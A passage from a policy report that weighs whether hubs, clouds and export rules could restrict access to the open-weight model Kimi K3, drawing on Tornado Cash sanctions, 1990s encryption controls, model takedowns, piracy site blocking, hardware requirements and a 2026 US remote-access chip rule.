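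In DL News' *Dirty crypto makes up growing share of assets in Tornado Cash*, Ari Redbord, TRM Labs' head of legal and government affairs, said criminals left because a pool with less money in it hides a thief less well, not because they worried about dealing with a sanctioned program. If he is right, the sanctions scared off lawful users, and the loss of those users then drove out many criminals.

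### How well the comparison fits model weights

That second step has no real equivalent for a model. K3 writes the same code however many people use it, so a criminal loses almost nothing when the lawful users leave. Nadler and Schär point out that anyone can copy the code of Tornado Cash and launch it at a new address, which would force the government to keep updating its list. But a copied mixer starts with an empty pool and gives its first users no cover, whereas a copy of K3's weights works as well as the original from the start.

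Stolen ether is of limited use to a thief until someone accepts it as payment or exchanges it for dollars. The recipient can see on the ledger that it came from Tornado Cash, and an exchange can then ask for proof of its origin. By contrast, when someone asks a model to find a flaw in a company's software, the answer is ordinary text, and people who later receive it have no record of which model produced it.

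Tornado Cash users also take a permanent risk, because their deposits stay on the ledger for investigators to find years later. Running a model offline creates no such record. The effect of a ban on K3 would also be much harder to measure. Downloads from Hugging Face might fall by 90%, but officials would not know how many users had stopped using the model and how many had gone to ModelScope or already had the files.

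The sanctions were also broader than an order to hubs and clouds would be. They applied to individual Americans as well as companies, so an American who made a deposit was breaking the law. Dutch police arrested one of the developers in Amsterdam within days, and American prosecutors charged two more in 2023. The 72% fall therefore combines the effects of restricting intermediaries and threatening users. A rule that only stopped Hugging Face from distributing K3 would give hobbyists no legal reason to delete a copy they already had.

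K3 might be easier to restrict than Tornado Cash, which costs little to use and which a person with some technical skill can reach without the website or a relayer. Most K3 users need a cloud or an inference provider every time. In that respect, a K3 provider's customers are more like Tornado Cash users than like people who own the files. A fall of the size that Brownworth and colleagues measured is believable among these customers, particularly companies with legal departments. We can learn very little from the Tornado Cash figures about people who run small models at home.

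### Encryption in the 1990s

The American export controls on encryption covered software with none of the features that made Tornado Cash vulnerable to sanctions. An encryption program works well even if only two people use it, its users do not need an exchange, and no public ledger records who runs it.

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In practice the government readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and an attacker can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so no conventional computer could try every 128-bit key.

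In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that encrypted email with long keys. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Customs investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it, because the export rules were more lenient for paper than for disks.

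Companies that sold software around the world complied. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit edition in the United States and a 40-bit one everywhere else. Many Americans also used the weaker edition because it was easier to get. Lotus won permission to sell its Notes office software abroad with 64-bit keys by making 24 of the bits readable to the National Security Agency, which left the agency only 40 to guess. 40-bit keys offered little protection. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to break a message encrypted by Netscape's export edition in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

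Within weeks of PGP's release, the controls had failed to stop all access to strong encryption, but for much of the decade they kept it out of the products most people used. PGP has no operator to count its users, so its use can't be measured as exactly as that of Tornado Cash.

The controls don't explain PGP's small following, though, because Americans could lawfully use the program at home and few did. One reason was that PGP was hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with it, and only a third succeeded. This supports the argument that most people take the easiest route, whatever the law says. For encryption, the easiest route was a browser that already had it built in, and the government could weaken that encryption by regulating a handful of companies.

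Users of Netscape's weak export edition had little reason to look for something better, because a page looked the same with a 40-bit key as with a 128-bit key. Those who did notice could get stronger encryption. The Australian programmer Eric Young wrote a free, full-strength encryption library outside American jurisdiction, and another Australian, Farrell McKay, published a tool that upgraded the export browser to 128 bits. A company would notice immediately if K3 disappeared from its cloud's catalogue, and would have to choose another model or another supplier. Business customers would therefore probably accept a ban less passively than Netscape's users accepted weak encryption.

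The US government lifted most of its export limits on retail encryption software in January 2000. The short keys used to comply with those limits stayed in use for years, because programmers often left support for them in servers and browsers. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on these short keys and then break the encryption, for American and foreign visitors alike.

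## Whether hubs can keep a removed model out of circulation

GitHub took down Tornado Cash's source code after the Treasury sanctioned the program, but people who already had the code could post it again. A model hub can likewise delete its own copy of a model's weights in minutes, but it can't control copies on users' machines or on other hubs.

No hub is known to have erased a popular model from the internet. It is less clear whether hubs can keep one out of ordinary use, because hardly anyone has measured how many people keep using a model after its removal.

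### What a hub can do

A hub can make a model harder to get without deleting it. Gorwa and Veale found that hubs generally prefer this to removal when a model has any plausible good use. A hub can drop the model from its search results and front page, disable the button that installs it on a rented machine, or require users to log in. GitHub appears to have required a login for a popular face-swapping program in 2018 and lifted the requirement a year later.

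Hugging Face also lets publishers gate a model, so that users must do something before they can download it. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, users often only have to share their username and email address with the publisher, though some models require more information or agreement to particular terms. Gorwa and Veale pointed out in 2023 that hubs did not verify these details, so the step could amount to "friction theatre". Hugging Face controlled Meta's Llama 2 more strictly that year, releasing it only to email addresses on a list that Meta supplied, but any approved user could pass the files on. Hugging Face's staff had considered gating GPT-4chan in 2022, but they blocked it after finding no gate or licence that would guarantee it was used only for research.

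A hub can also block visitors from a particular country, though they can get around that with a VPN. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked GitHub to take down programs that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, because they broke Chinese law. In 2023 Gorwa and Veale could still open many of them from Europe, so GitHub had apparently not removed them worldwide.

Hugging Face's policy lets it restrict anything that breaches an applicable licence. In 2023 it removed a similar model, which made Xi sing, because the licence of the underlying software forbade political use. Licences therefore allow a hub to remove models that no law forbids. But the developer writes the licence, and Moonshot wants people to copy Kimi K3. Licence enforcement can help a developer limit its own model, but it gives a government very little to use against a developer that wants its model to spread.

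### File fingerprints and derivatives

Hubs identify files by a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and different files almost never do. After removing a model, a hub can list the fingerprints of the model's files and reject any matching upload. This requires almost no resources and catches renamed copies, because the fingerprint doesn't depend on the file's name.

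Changing even one number in a model file produces a completely different fingerprint. Compression rounds nearly all of the model's weights, retraining adjusts them, and merging combines them with another model's. Converting the model to a different file format also changes the fingerprint, even if the model behaves exactly the same.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 for each original. A list of fingerprints made from the originals would have missed every compressed copy.

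The simplest way for a hub to find derivatives of a removed model is to ask publishers which model each upload came from. Hugging Face's model pages can name the base model, and most publishers seem willing to provide it. 10a Labs identified the base model of all but 6% of the repositories it collected. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models advertised for harmful uses on eight hubs, found that 92% named their base model. But a ban on derivatives would give publishers a reason to hide the base model, which these publishers did not have.

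Researchers have also developed tests for whether one model was derived from another that do not rely on the publisher's word. If a hub has the weights of both models, it can compare them directly, because retraining usually changes the weights only a little. If it can only query the models, it can compare their answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave pairs of models the same prompts, measured how often both chose the same next token, and flagged pairs that agreed much more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs they flagged were related, and they found 80 to 90% of the derived models.

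Those are good results for ordinary derivatives, but the largest model in the tests had four billion parameters, and K3 has 700 times as many. A hub would also be testing some models that people had altered to avoid detection. Even if a test wrongly flagged only 1% of unrelated models, that would be nearly 30,000 of the three million on Hugging Face.

A test may not settle whether one model was built from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI compared patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built on Qwen, which Huawei denied. A publisher facing removal from a hub would also have an incentive to contest a result like this, and the hub would have to decide who was right.

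Published descriptions are a weak guide to a model's ancestry. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites research that found "sibling" models, made from the same parent, were often more alike than parent and child. That research compared largely the models' descriptions and other published details, not their weights. It suggests that a reviewer who knows only the banned original could easily overlook its descendants, and that a list of known derivatives would help.

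### What the Qwen family implies

A rule that covered derivatives of Qwen would apply to more than 170,000 models by 凤凰网's count, or more than 200,000 according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Even the lower figure is about 6% of the public models on the hub.

Hubs could manage to remove the derivatives that declare their origin. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, 170,000 models would take about 28,000 hours, or a year's work for fourteen people. The 180 to 210 new derivatives a day would need about six more people. Removal would be a greater burden on the people who made these models, most of whom have nothing to do with Alibaba. A narrower rule could spare some of them, depending on where it drew the line. The Senate's defence bill tries to draw that line with its definition of a derivative.

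Undeclared derivatives are harder to find, but a hub that only wants to limit ordinary use can leave most of them alone. Nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads go to about 44,000 repositories, so its staff could check those carefully and skip the rest. Someone determined to get a banned model would then look among the millions of unchecked repositories.

### Older removals

In 2019 a programmer released DeepNude, which turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes, and withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people reconstructed the model at its core and posted it on GitHub. GitHub disabled those projects for breaking its rules, but Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in the autumn of 2023.

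In 2021, GitHub removed code showing how to attack Microsoft's Exchange email software through flaws that hacking groups were already using. Security researchers objected, since they routinely publish such code once a company has fixed a flaw. Their complaint had extra force because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting users, GitHub adopted a narrower policy aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malware during an attack. Model hubs would face similar objections if they removed AI models that are good at finding software flaws, since defenders want those models too.

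The leak of Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case involving a language model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later, somebody posted them on a message board as a torrent, which stays available as long as a few people keep sharing the files. After Meta sent copyright takedown notices, GitHub removed a script that downloaded the weights, and Hugging Face disabled at least one copy. Other copies, converted to a more convenient format, stayed on Hugging Face for months. Within weeks of the leak, programmers were running LLaMA on laptops.

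The notices and the licence seem to have had more effect on companies. In April 2023 a group that included the American firm Together began to recreate LLaMA's training data from public sources, so that anyone could train a similar model and use it commercially. This would have been largely pointless if businesses had been willing to use the leaked files. In July Meta gave businesses a simpler option by releasing Llama 2 for commercial use.

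### Models that imitate real people

The best measurements of a large removal come from Civitai, a hub for image models. Most of its files are adapters, small add-ons that teach a larger model to draw a style, character or person. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied more than 230,000 Civitai models and found that 33,804 of the adapters, about 15%, imitated real people. Many people used such adapters to make sexual images of women without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford study of Civitai and Hugging Face, counted over 34,000 models of this kind, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times.

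In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A month earlier, under the same pressure, it had stopped creators from earning money on such content and made it harder to find, 404 Media reported. Payment companies did not control the files, but they could cut off the hub's income. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites Civitai as a site that turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment processors withdrew.

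Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and users organised on the chat service Discord to copy the files first. This was predictable, because when Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites. A government that announced a ban on K3 and then invited public comment for a month would give people the same opportunity to copy it.

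By July 2025 more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face under uninformative names, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a tenth of the total after two months. The real share was probably higher, since the reporter could find only copies that the archivists had indexed. The reporter worked from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, which included Civitai's fingerprint for each file. Hugging Face could have used the same list to block unaltered copies.

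Later studies looked at archives that collect models from several hubs, including models the hubs have deleted. *Monet* found 8,318 models in one such archive that advertised harmful uses, mostly sexual images and copyrighted characters. Of these, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai, where they had first appeared. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found a much higher share, 63%, among archived sexual models that users of an anonymous forum had recommended to one another.

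The two percentages cover different sets of models. *Monet* counted everything of this type in the archive, including thousands of models that were still on their original hubs. Cui and colleagues counted the models that people shared for making sexual images of particular women, and hubs are most likely to delete those. Neither figure is the share of deleted models that survived. To calculate that share, researchers would need a full list of the models the hubs deleted and would have to search for each one. 404 Media's rough figure of a tenth comes closest to it.

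A small number of accounts do much of the copying. *Monet* traced 3,820 archived files to 424 Hugging Face accounts, and a third of the repositories that held them contained more than 100 model files each. Among language models without safeguards, 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three, which had made 11% of the copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs concludes that repackaging makes the supply hard to suppress, but a hub could remove much of it by closing these few accounts. Copies on other sites would remain, and new accounts could replace the closed ones.

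Hugging Face did much less than it could. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that a few users had uploaded much of the Civitai collection, and that the models were still up more than a week after the 404 Media article. When Transformer sent the company a list of addresses, it deleted some of the models and left the accounts open. Hugging Face's content policy already banned sexual content made without the subject's consent, so the problem was enforcement. At the time, neither American nor British law explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images, even though sharing the images was illegal in both countries.

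Hugging Face also hosts apps that let people run models in the browser without downloading them. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, July 2026) reported that only 3% of the image-editing apps it audited there showed any sign of checking their output. Within days of press coverage, a member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask the company what review such apps went through before they became public. Such a letter isn't binding, but a company that expects more of them may start removing models before anyone complains.

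### Where the files go

Some of the models that Civitai deleted went to Hugging Face, a larger and more respectable hub that had different payment arrangements and wasn't under the same pressure. Other hubs copy models from their competitors to enlarge their collections. In *Monet*'s data, 41% of the models were on a hub that said it had taken them from somewhere else. This copying happens without any decision by the developer, and often before a removal. The day after Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025, the archive took in a large batch of Civitai models, which accounted for 79% of the harmful models it added that month. New uploads of harmful models to Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

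Others moved to places with no moderators. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief jump in the sharing of models and related files on an anonymous forum in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban. The timing suggests displacement but does not prove it. The study also quotes a forum user who said one expert shared models only by torrent "because he is American". If that is true, fear of American law changed how he distributed the files but did not stop him from sharing them.

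Torrents suit small files better than large ones. An adapter can be smaller than a film, and the whole LLaMA leak came to about 220 gigabytes. K3 is seven times that size. A torrent of K3 would need people willing to give up that much disk space and a lot of bandwidth, and it would slow down or stop working if they lost interest.

People hardly need torrents to get K3, however, because ModelScope, a large and lawful hub, carries an official copy. *Monet* covered eight hubs, including ModelScope, and found that harmful image models averaged 581 downloads each there, compared with 699 on Hugging Face, so ModelScope is a working alternative even for such models.

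ModelScope has to follow Chinese law. *Monet* describes four developers who filled the descriptions of their image models with 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases, so that if anyone copied the models to a hub with strict censorship, its filters might delete the copies.

### Blocking one site or many

Britain's experience with film piracy is the best evidence on whether closing several sources at once helps. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, the dominant piracy site, in 2012, then 19 video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The sites stayed online, and the blocks only stopped British subscribers from reaching them in the usual way.

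Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three. The analysis of the 2014 blocks used monthly records of more than 50,000 British internet users, according to Copyright Evidence's summary, *Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016)*. The researchers grouped people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand and compared changes in each group's behaviour. For example, if people who had never used the sites also watched more Netflix, the researchers would not attribute that part of the change to the blocks.

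Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal sites. Its users went to other piracy sites or used VPNs. After 53 sites were blocked in 2014, visits to those sites fell by about 90%, and total piracy among the affected users fell by 22%. Danaher and colleagues found that the same users increased their use of legal subscription sites by 7% to 12%. They attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site, which is small after a single block but grows much greater when most of the familiar sites are blocked together.

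The 2014 blocks covered nearly three times as many sites as those of 2013 but had a smaller effect, probably because the 2013 list included more of the popular sites. Later research has found mixed effects on the piracy sites that remain open, and nobody has established how long the gains last, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened after a leading site for sexual deepfakes shut down in May 2025. The site closed after a service provider cut it off, within a week of the House of Representatives passing a law against such images. The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, using each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the closure and the new law. Actual activity on all three stayed at or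 above that estimate, and some gained new contributors.

On one of the sites the increase began before either event, so the closure cannot explain all of it. The researchers also found no sign that the three sites were taking deepfakes down. The study is therefore evidence about closing one site while its rivals carry on as before. Civitai's ban was similar, because Hugging Face continued to host the banned models.

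In one respect, a block works less well on model files than on pirated films, because someone who wants K3 has to find it only once, while people who watch pirated films need a new one every few days and run into the block each time. But a company that wants to stay up to date would face the same inconvenience with K3.1 a few months later and with each release after that.

An order to Hugging Face alone would resemble the 2012 block, because ModelScope and the inference providers would still offer K3. An order to all the American hubs and providers would be closer to the blocks of 2013 and 2014. The US government would find it harder than a British court to block ModelScope as well, because site blocking is not yet an established remedy in the United States, though TorrentFreak reports that copyright owners are lobbying for it.

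Under the broader order, a company could still get K3, but it would have to download the files from China, satisfy its own lawyers and security staff, and run the model without help from its usual suppliers. Most companies would probably choose another model. An individual with a gigabit connection could download K3 from ModelScope in about three and a half hours, but would then need a machine able to run it.

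## Which models still need a cloud to run

To run Kimi K3 after downloading it from ModelScope, a user needs a machine with enough memory to hold its files, and few people or companies own one. A rule on clouds could therefore limit the use of K3 even after copies had spread widely. It would not limit the use of models small enough to run on a gaming PC.

### The memory Kimi K3 needs

A model's size in memory is the number of its weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each, or 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot AI published K3 in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which also stores a scaling factor for every block of 32 numbers. That raises the average to 4.25 bits. The rest of the difference presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher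 precision.

In *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, a discussion on Hugging Face, someone defending a hardware guide insisted that Moonshot had released the weights at 16 bits each. The files would then take up 5.6 terabytes, so the guide was wrong. Moonshot also used the 4-bit format during the later stages of training, so there is little to gain from running K3 at 8 bits.

The table shows how many chips it takes just to hold the weights. The 32-gigabyte card is the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, and the 192-gigabyte chip is Nvidia's B200, made for data centres.

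| Model | Size in gigabytes | 32 GB gaming cards | 192 GB data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 at 8 bits | 2,800 | 88 | 15 |
| K3 as published | 1,560 | 49 | 9 |
| K3 at exactly 4 bits | 1,400 | 44 | 8 |
| K3 at 2.5 bits | about 875 | 28 | 5 |
| K3, a heavily compressed version | 594 | 19 | 4 |
| A model of 30 billion weights at 4 bits | 15 | 1 | 1 |

These are minimums, because the inference engine also needs working memory for the text of each conversation, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at a time. Data-centre chips usually come eight to a server, so K3 as published is slightly too large for one server of B200s. It fits on a server with eight of the newer B300 chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each, and Dell's copy of the model card lists a server of that type as compatible. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, notes that Nvidia's older H100 and H200 can load the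 weights but have to convert them while running, which slows them down. It takes about 20 H100s to hold K3.

Forty-nine gaming cards would cost about $120,000 at 2025 prices and draw about 28 kilowatts at full load. Hardly anyone will build that at home, so most users will realistically either rent chips or pay an inference provider.

Renting makes little sense for one person. A K3 guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, gives a speed of about 20 tokens a second on B200s. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens, so an hour's output at that speed, 72,000 tokens, would cost $1.08. Chips of this class rent for dollars an hour each. At an assumed $4 an hour per B200, two servers of eight chips would cost $64 an hour. A company with many simultaneous requests can spread that cost across them. A customer who wants to keep data away from the provider may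 think it worth paying, as might someone the providers had refused. At that rate, a day of K3 would cost about $1,500, which would put off a casual user but not a well-funded criminal group.

### Running K3 on less

Compression reduces the hardware a model needs by rounding its weights more coarsely. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of them at 2.5 bits, so Kimi K3 fits on one server with eight H200s. Unsloth's smallest version is nominally 1-bit but averages about 1.7 bits per weight and takes up 594 gigabytes. Unsloth reports in *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* that it ran this version on four B200s at 36 tokens a second.

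Some very well-equipped desktops come close to running Kimi K3. Atomic Chat's *Kimi K3 GGUF* offers a version of about 540 gigabytes but warns that even this exceeds the 512 gigabytes of memory that good machines have at most. The blogger Faizee, in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, suggests connecting a Mac Studio, Apple's most powerful desktop, to a second device with 128 gigabytes. For the model as published, a participant in the Hugging Face discussion recommended a cluster of sixteen DGX Sparks, small Nvidia desktops that cost about $4,000 each at launch in 2025. At that price the cluster would cost roughly $64,000 before cables and switches, which a small firm or a rich enthusiast could afford.

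It is unclear how much ability K3 loses in compression. Unsloth gave its 1-bit version, the full K3 and two closed models the same prompt for an animation of an aquarium that cracks and bursts. The company avoided ranking its version above the others. One prompt can't show how well the compressed model would program for several hours, during which small errors can accumulate.

A user without enough memory can also run a model by reading its weights from disk as needed. Faizee describes a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory that ran K3 this way from a two-terabyte drive. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits, and a fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second. At that speed, each token would take around seven seconds and a 500-token answer about an hour. Keeping the most-used weights in memory or compressing the model more heavily would speed this up.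 But K3 always reasons at length before it answers, so the wait would often be much longer. This is fast enough for someone who can wait overnight for one answer, but too slow for running a business.

### Models that run at home

A model of 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on a single 32-gigabyte gaming card with 17 gigabytes left for working memory. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio download and run models of this kind on an ordinary computer, without a cloud.

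Such models are weaker than K3, but the gap closes fairly quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models able to run on one RTX 5090 matched the most capable models of any kind from 6 to 12 months before. Longterm Wiki's copy of the estimate shows a lag of 7 months for the most recent cards, which could run models of up to 40 billion weights. Leading open models of any size trail closed ones by roughly two to five months, so much of the lag is not due to the limits of the user's computer.

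Epoch AI itself warned that the practical lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Two of the four measures behind the estimate, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, are sets of exam questions, and models that do equally well on these can differ greatly at longer work. In Moonshot's own results, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 scored 91.2 on GPQA Diamond against K3's 93.5, but only 13 against 42 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. GLM 5.2 is far too big for a gaming card, so this comparison doesn't measure home models, but it suggests that a lag measured mainly on exams understates how far home models trail as agents.

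A government that controls clouds could therefore delay the spread of any given level of exam performance by about a year, and perhaps longer for performance on long tasks. After that, K3 would still need a data centre, but a smaller model with similar scores would not.

Compression also lets a given card hold a bigger model. A 32-gigabyte card can hold about 64 billion weights at 4 bits and about 100 billion at 2.5 bits, before allowing for working memory, though using fewer bits makes the model's answers worse. Better training has probably mattered more. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which accounts for only a factor of two. Most of the rest must have come from smaller models that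 do the same work, more efficient software and competition on price. Chip controls have little effect on the first two, because developers can publish better small models and faster software for everyone to use.

### What a cloud can see

A cloud that rents out bare machines can see the customer's name, machines and bill, and how much data moves in and out. If a customer downloaded 1.56 terabytes from Hugging Face and then kept sixteen B200s busy for a month, the cloud could guess that the customer was running a very large model. It could hardly tell K3 from another model of similar size, and it would have even less evidence if the customer fetched the files through a different service.

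A cloud company could in principle look inside the machines it runs, but its contracts usually promise that it won't. Banks and hospitals rent from it partly because of that promise. Some customers also use confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted even while working on it, so the cloud company's own staff can't read it.

A January 2025 US rule on closed weights, which the government never enforced, covered foreign customers who trained a model on American machines and then exported it. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that in some cases a cloud provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if necessary, apply for a licence. Customers could avoid this check by falsely saying they had no plans to export.

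Gomes proposes a technical fix called attestation, in which chips produce a verifiable record of their work that an inspector could check without reading the customer's data. Chips without these records would be limited in how much computing they could do. Attestation might eventually let a cloud confirm that a customer was not running a banned model, but manufacturers would have to build it into their chips, and Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use pose a difficulty. It would also have to distinguish a banned model from a slightly retrained copy, the same problem that hubs face with derivatives.

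### Identity checks and their costs

Because cloud providers mostly see their customers and not the models they run, regulators have turned to know-your-customer checks, a practice borrowed from banking. The provider verifies each customer's identity, finds out who owns the customer, and refuses anyone on a prohibited list.

American export rules already require such checks in some cases. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must use rigorous identity checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other places, including users whose parent company is based there, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment. The exporter must also give the department a description of the buyer's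 checks, according to a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Customer checks burden everyone a cloud serves, most of whom are harmless. Checking a passport is easy, but tracing the ownership of a company registered in Singapore through two holding companies takes a trained person and some time, and the answer may change when someone sells shares. Large clouds have compliance departments for this, but small ones have to hire someone or buy the service, so strict checks favour the biggest companies. Customers also hand over personal documents that a thief could steal, and a researcher in a country without reliable company records may fail the check through no fault of their own.

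Regulators could limit these costs by checking only customers who rent a lot of computing power. This works well for a rule against training, which takes hundreds or thousands of chips. It works much less well for a rule against running K3, because a startup or university lab may also rent 20 H100s to train a modest model of its own. A threshold low enough to catch every K3 user would cover these customers too. The checks would tell the cloud who its customers were but not what they were running, so they work best when the government wants to exclude particular people or companies. To exclude a particular model, the cloud would also need a way to recognise it.

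### The rule of November 2026

The most far-reaching control on clouds now in force applies to companies rather than models. Export rules already barred the sale of the best American chips to China, but since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that letting a foreigner use a computer remotely was not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the department repeated this position in 2014, so a data centre in Malaysia could rent a Chinese company chips that the company was not allowed to buy.

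Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides each application case by case. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it starts serving such customers, and one that was serving them before the rule has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

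The department now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if someone reports the shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. The rule counts networked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading Chinese customers across linked sites. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 H100s.

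K3 as published needs about 20 chips, so a data centre could run some 37 copies of it for Chinese customers without a licence. For a company that wants to train K3's successor, 750 chips would be a severe constraint. The department writes that it wants to prevent "training or running of advanced SI models" (it uses "super intelligence" for AI), and the rule would also affect large Chinese services that run models abroad. But the rule does not depend on which model is involved, so an American insurer can still rent machines in Virginia to run K3, and anyone can still download it.

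The same document deletes the export category that the Biden administration created for model weights. The United States has thus extended its controls on computing power while dropping its only export control specific to weights. The deletion makes no practical difference for open models, because the category never covered published ones. The new rule should reduce the number and perhaps the quality of future Chinese releases, but it isn't aimed at restricting access to existing ones.

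### Early evidence on the rule

In mid-November, days before the rule appeared, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they feared new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented power is in South-East Asia.

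ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power and that the company's next models would probably take longer to train. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's latest chips in Indonesia, according to The News International. Zhipu had planned to release GLM 5.5, a three-trillion-parameter model, in November, but the release may now slip into 2027.

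Zhipu's delay is weak evidence about the rule's effects. American labs had been blocking attempts to copy their models, and The News International reports that this had already held up GLM 5.5 before November. A company may also blame the rule for a delay that would have happened anyway. The other reports are about expectations and contracts, and it's too early for other evidence.

Data-centre owners and their lenders have reacted too. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that investors are now reassessing the risk. Garcia Herrero estimates that about 32% of the working capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand has Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63% if all the unidentified tenants were Chinese.

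Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices for chips, Malaysia's imports of servers and the number of licences Washington grants to data centres with Chinese tenants. Falling rental prices in Johor would suggest that Chinese customers had left and nobody had replaced them.

### Where the computing goes

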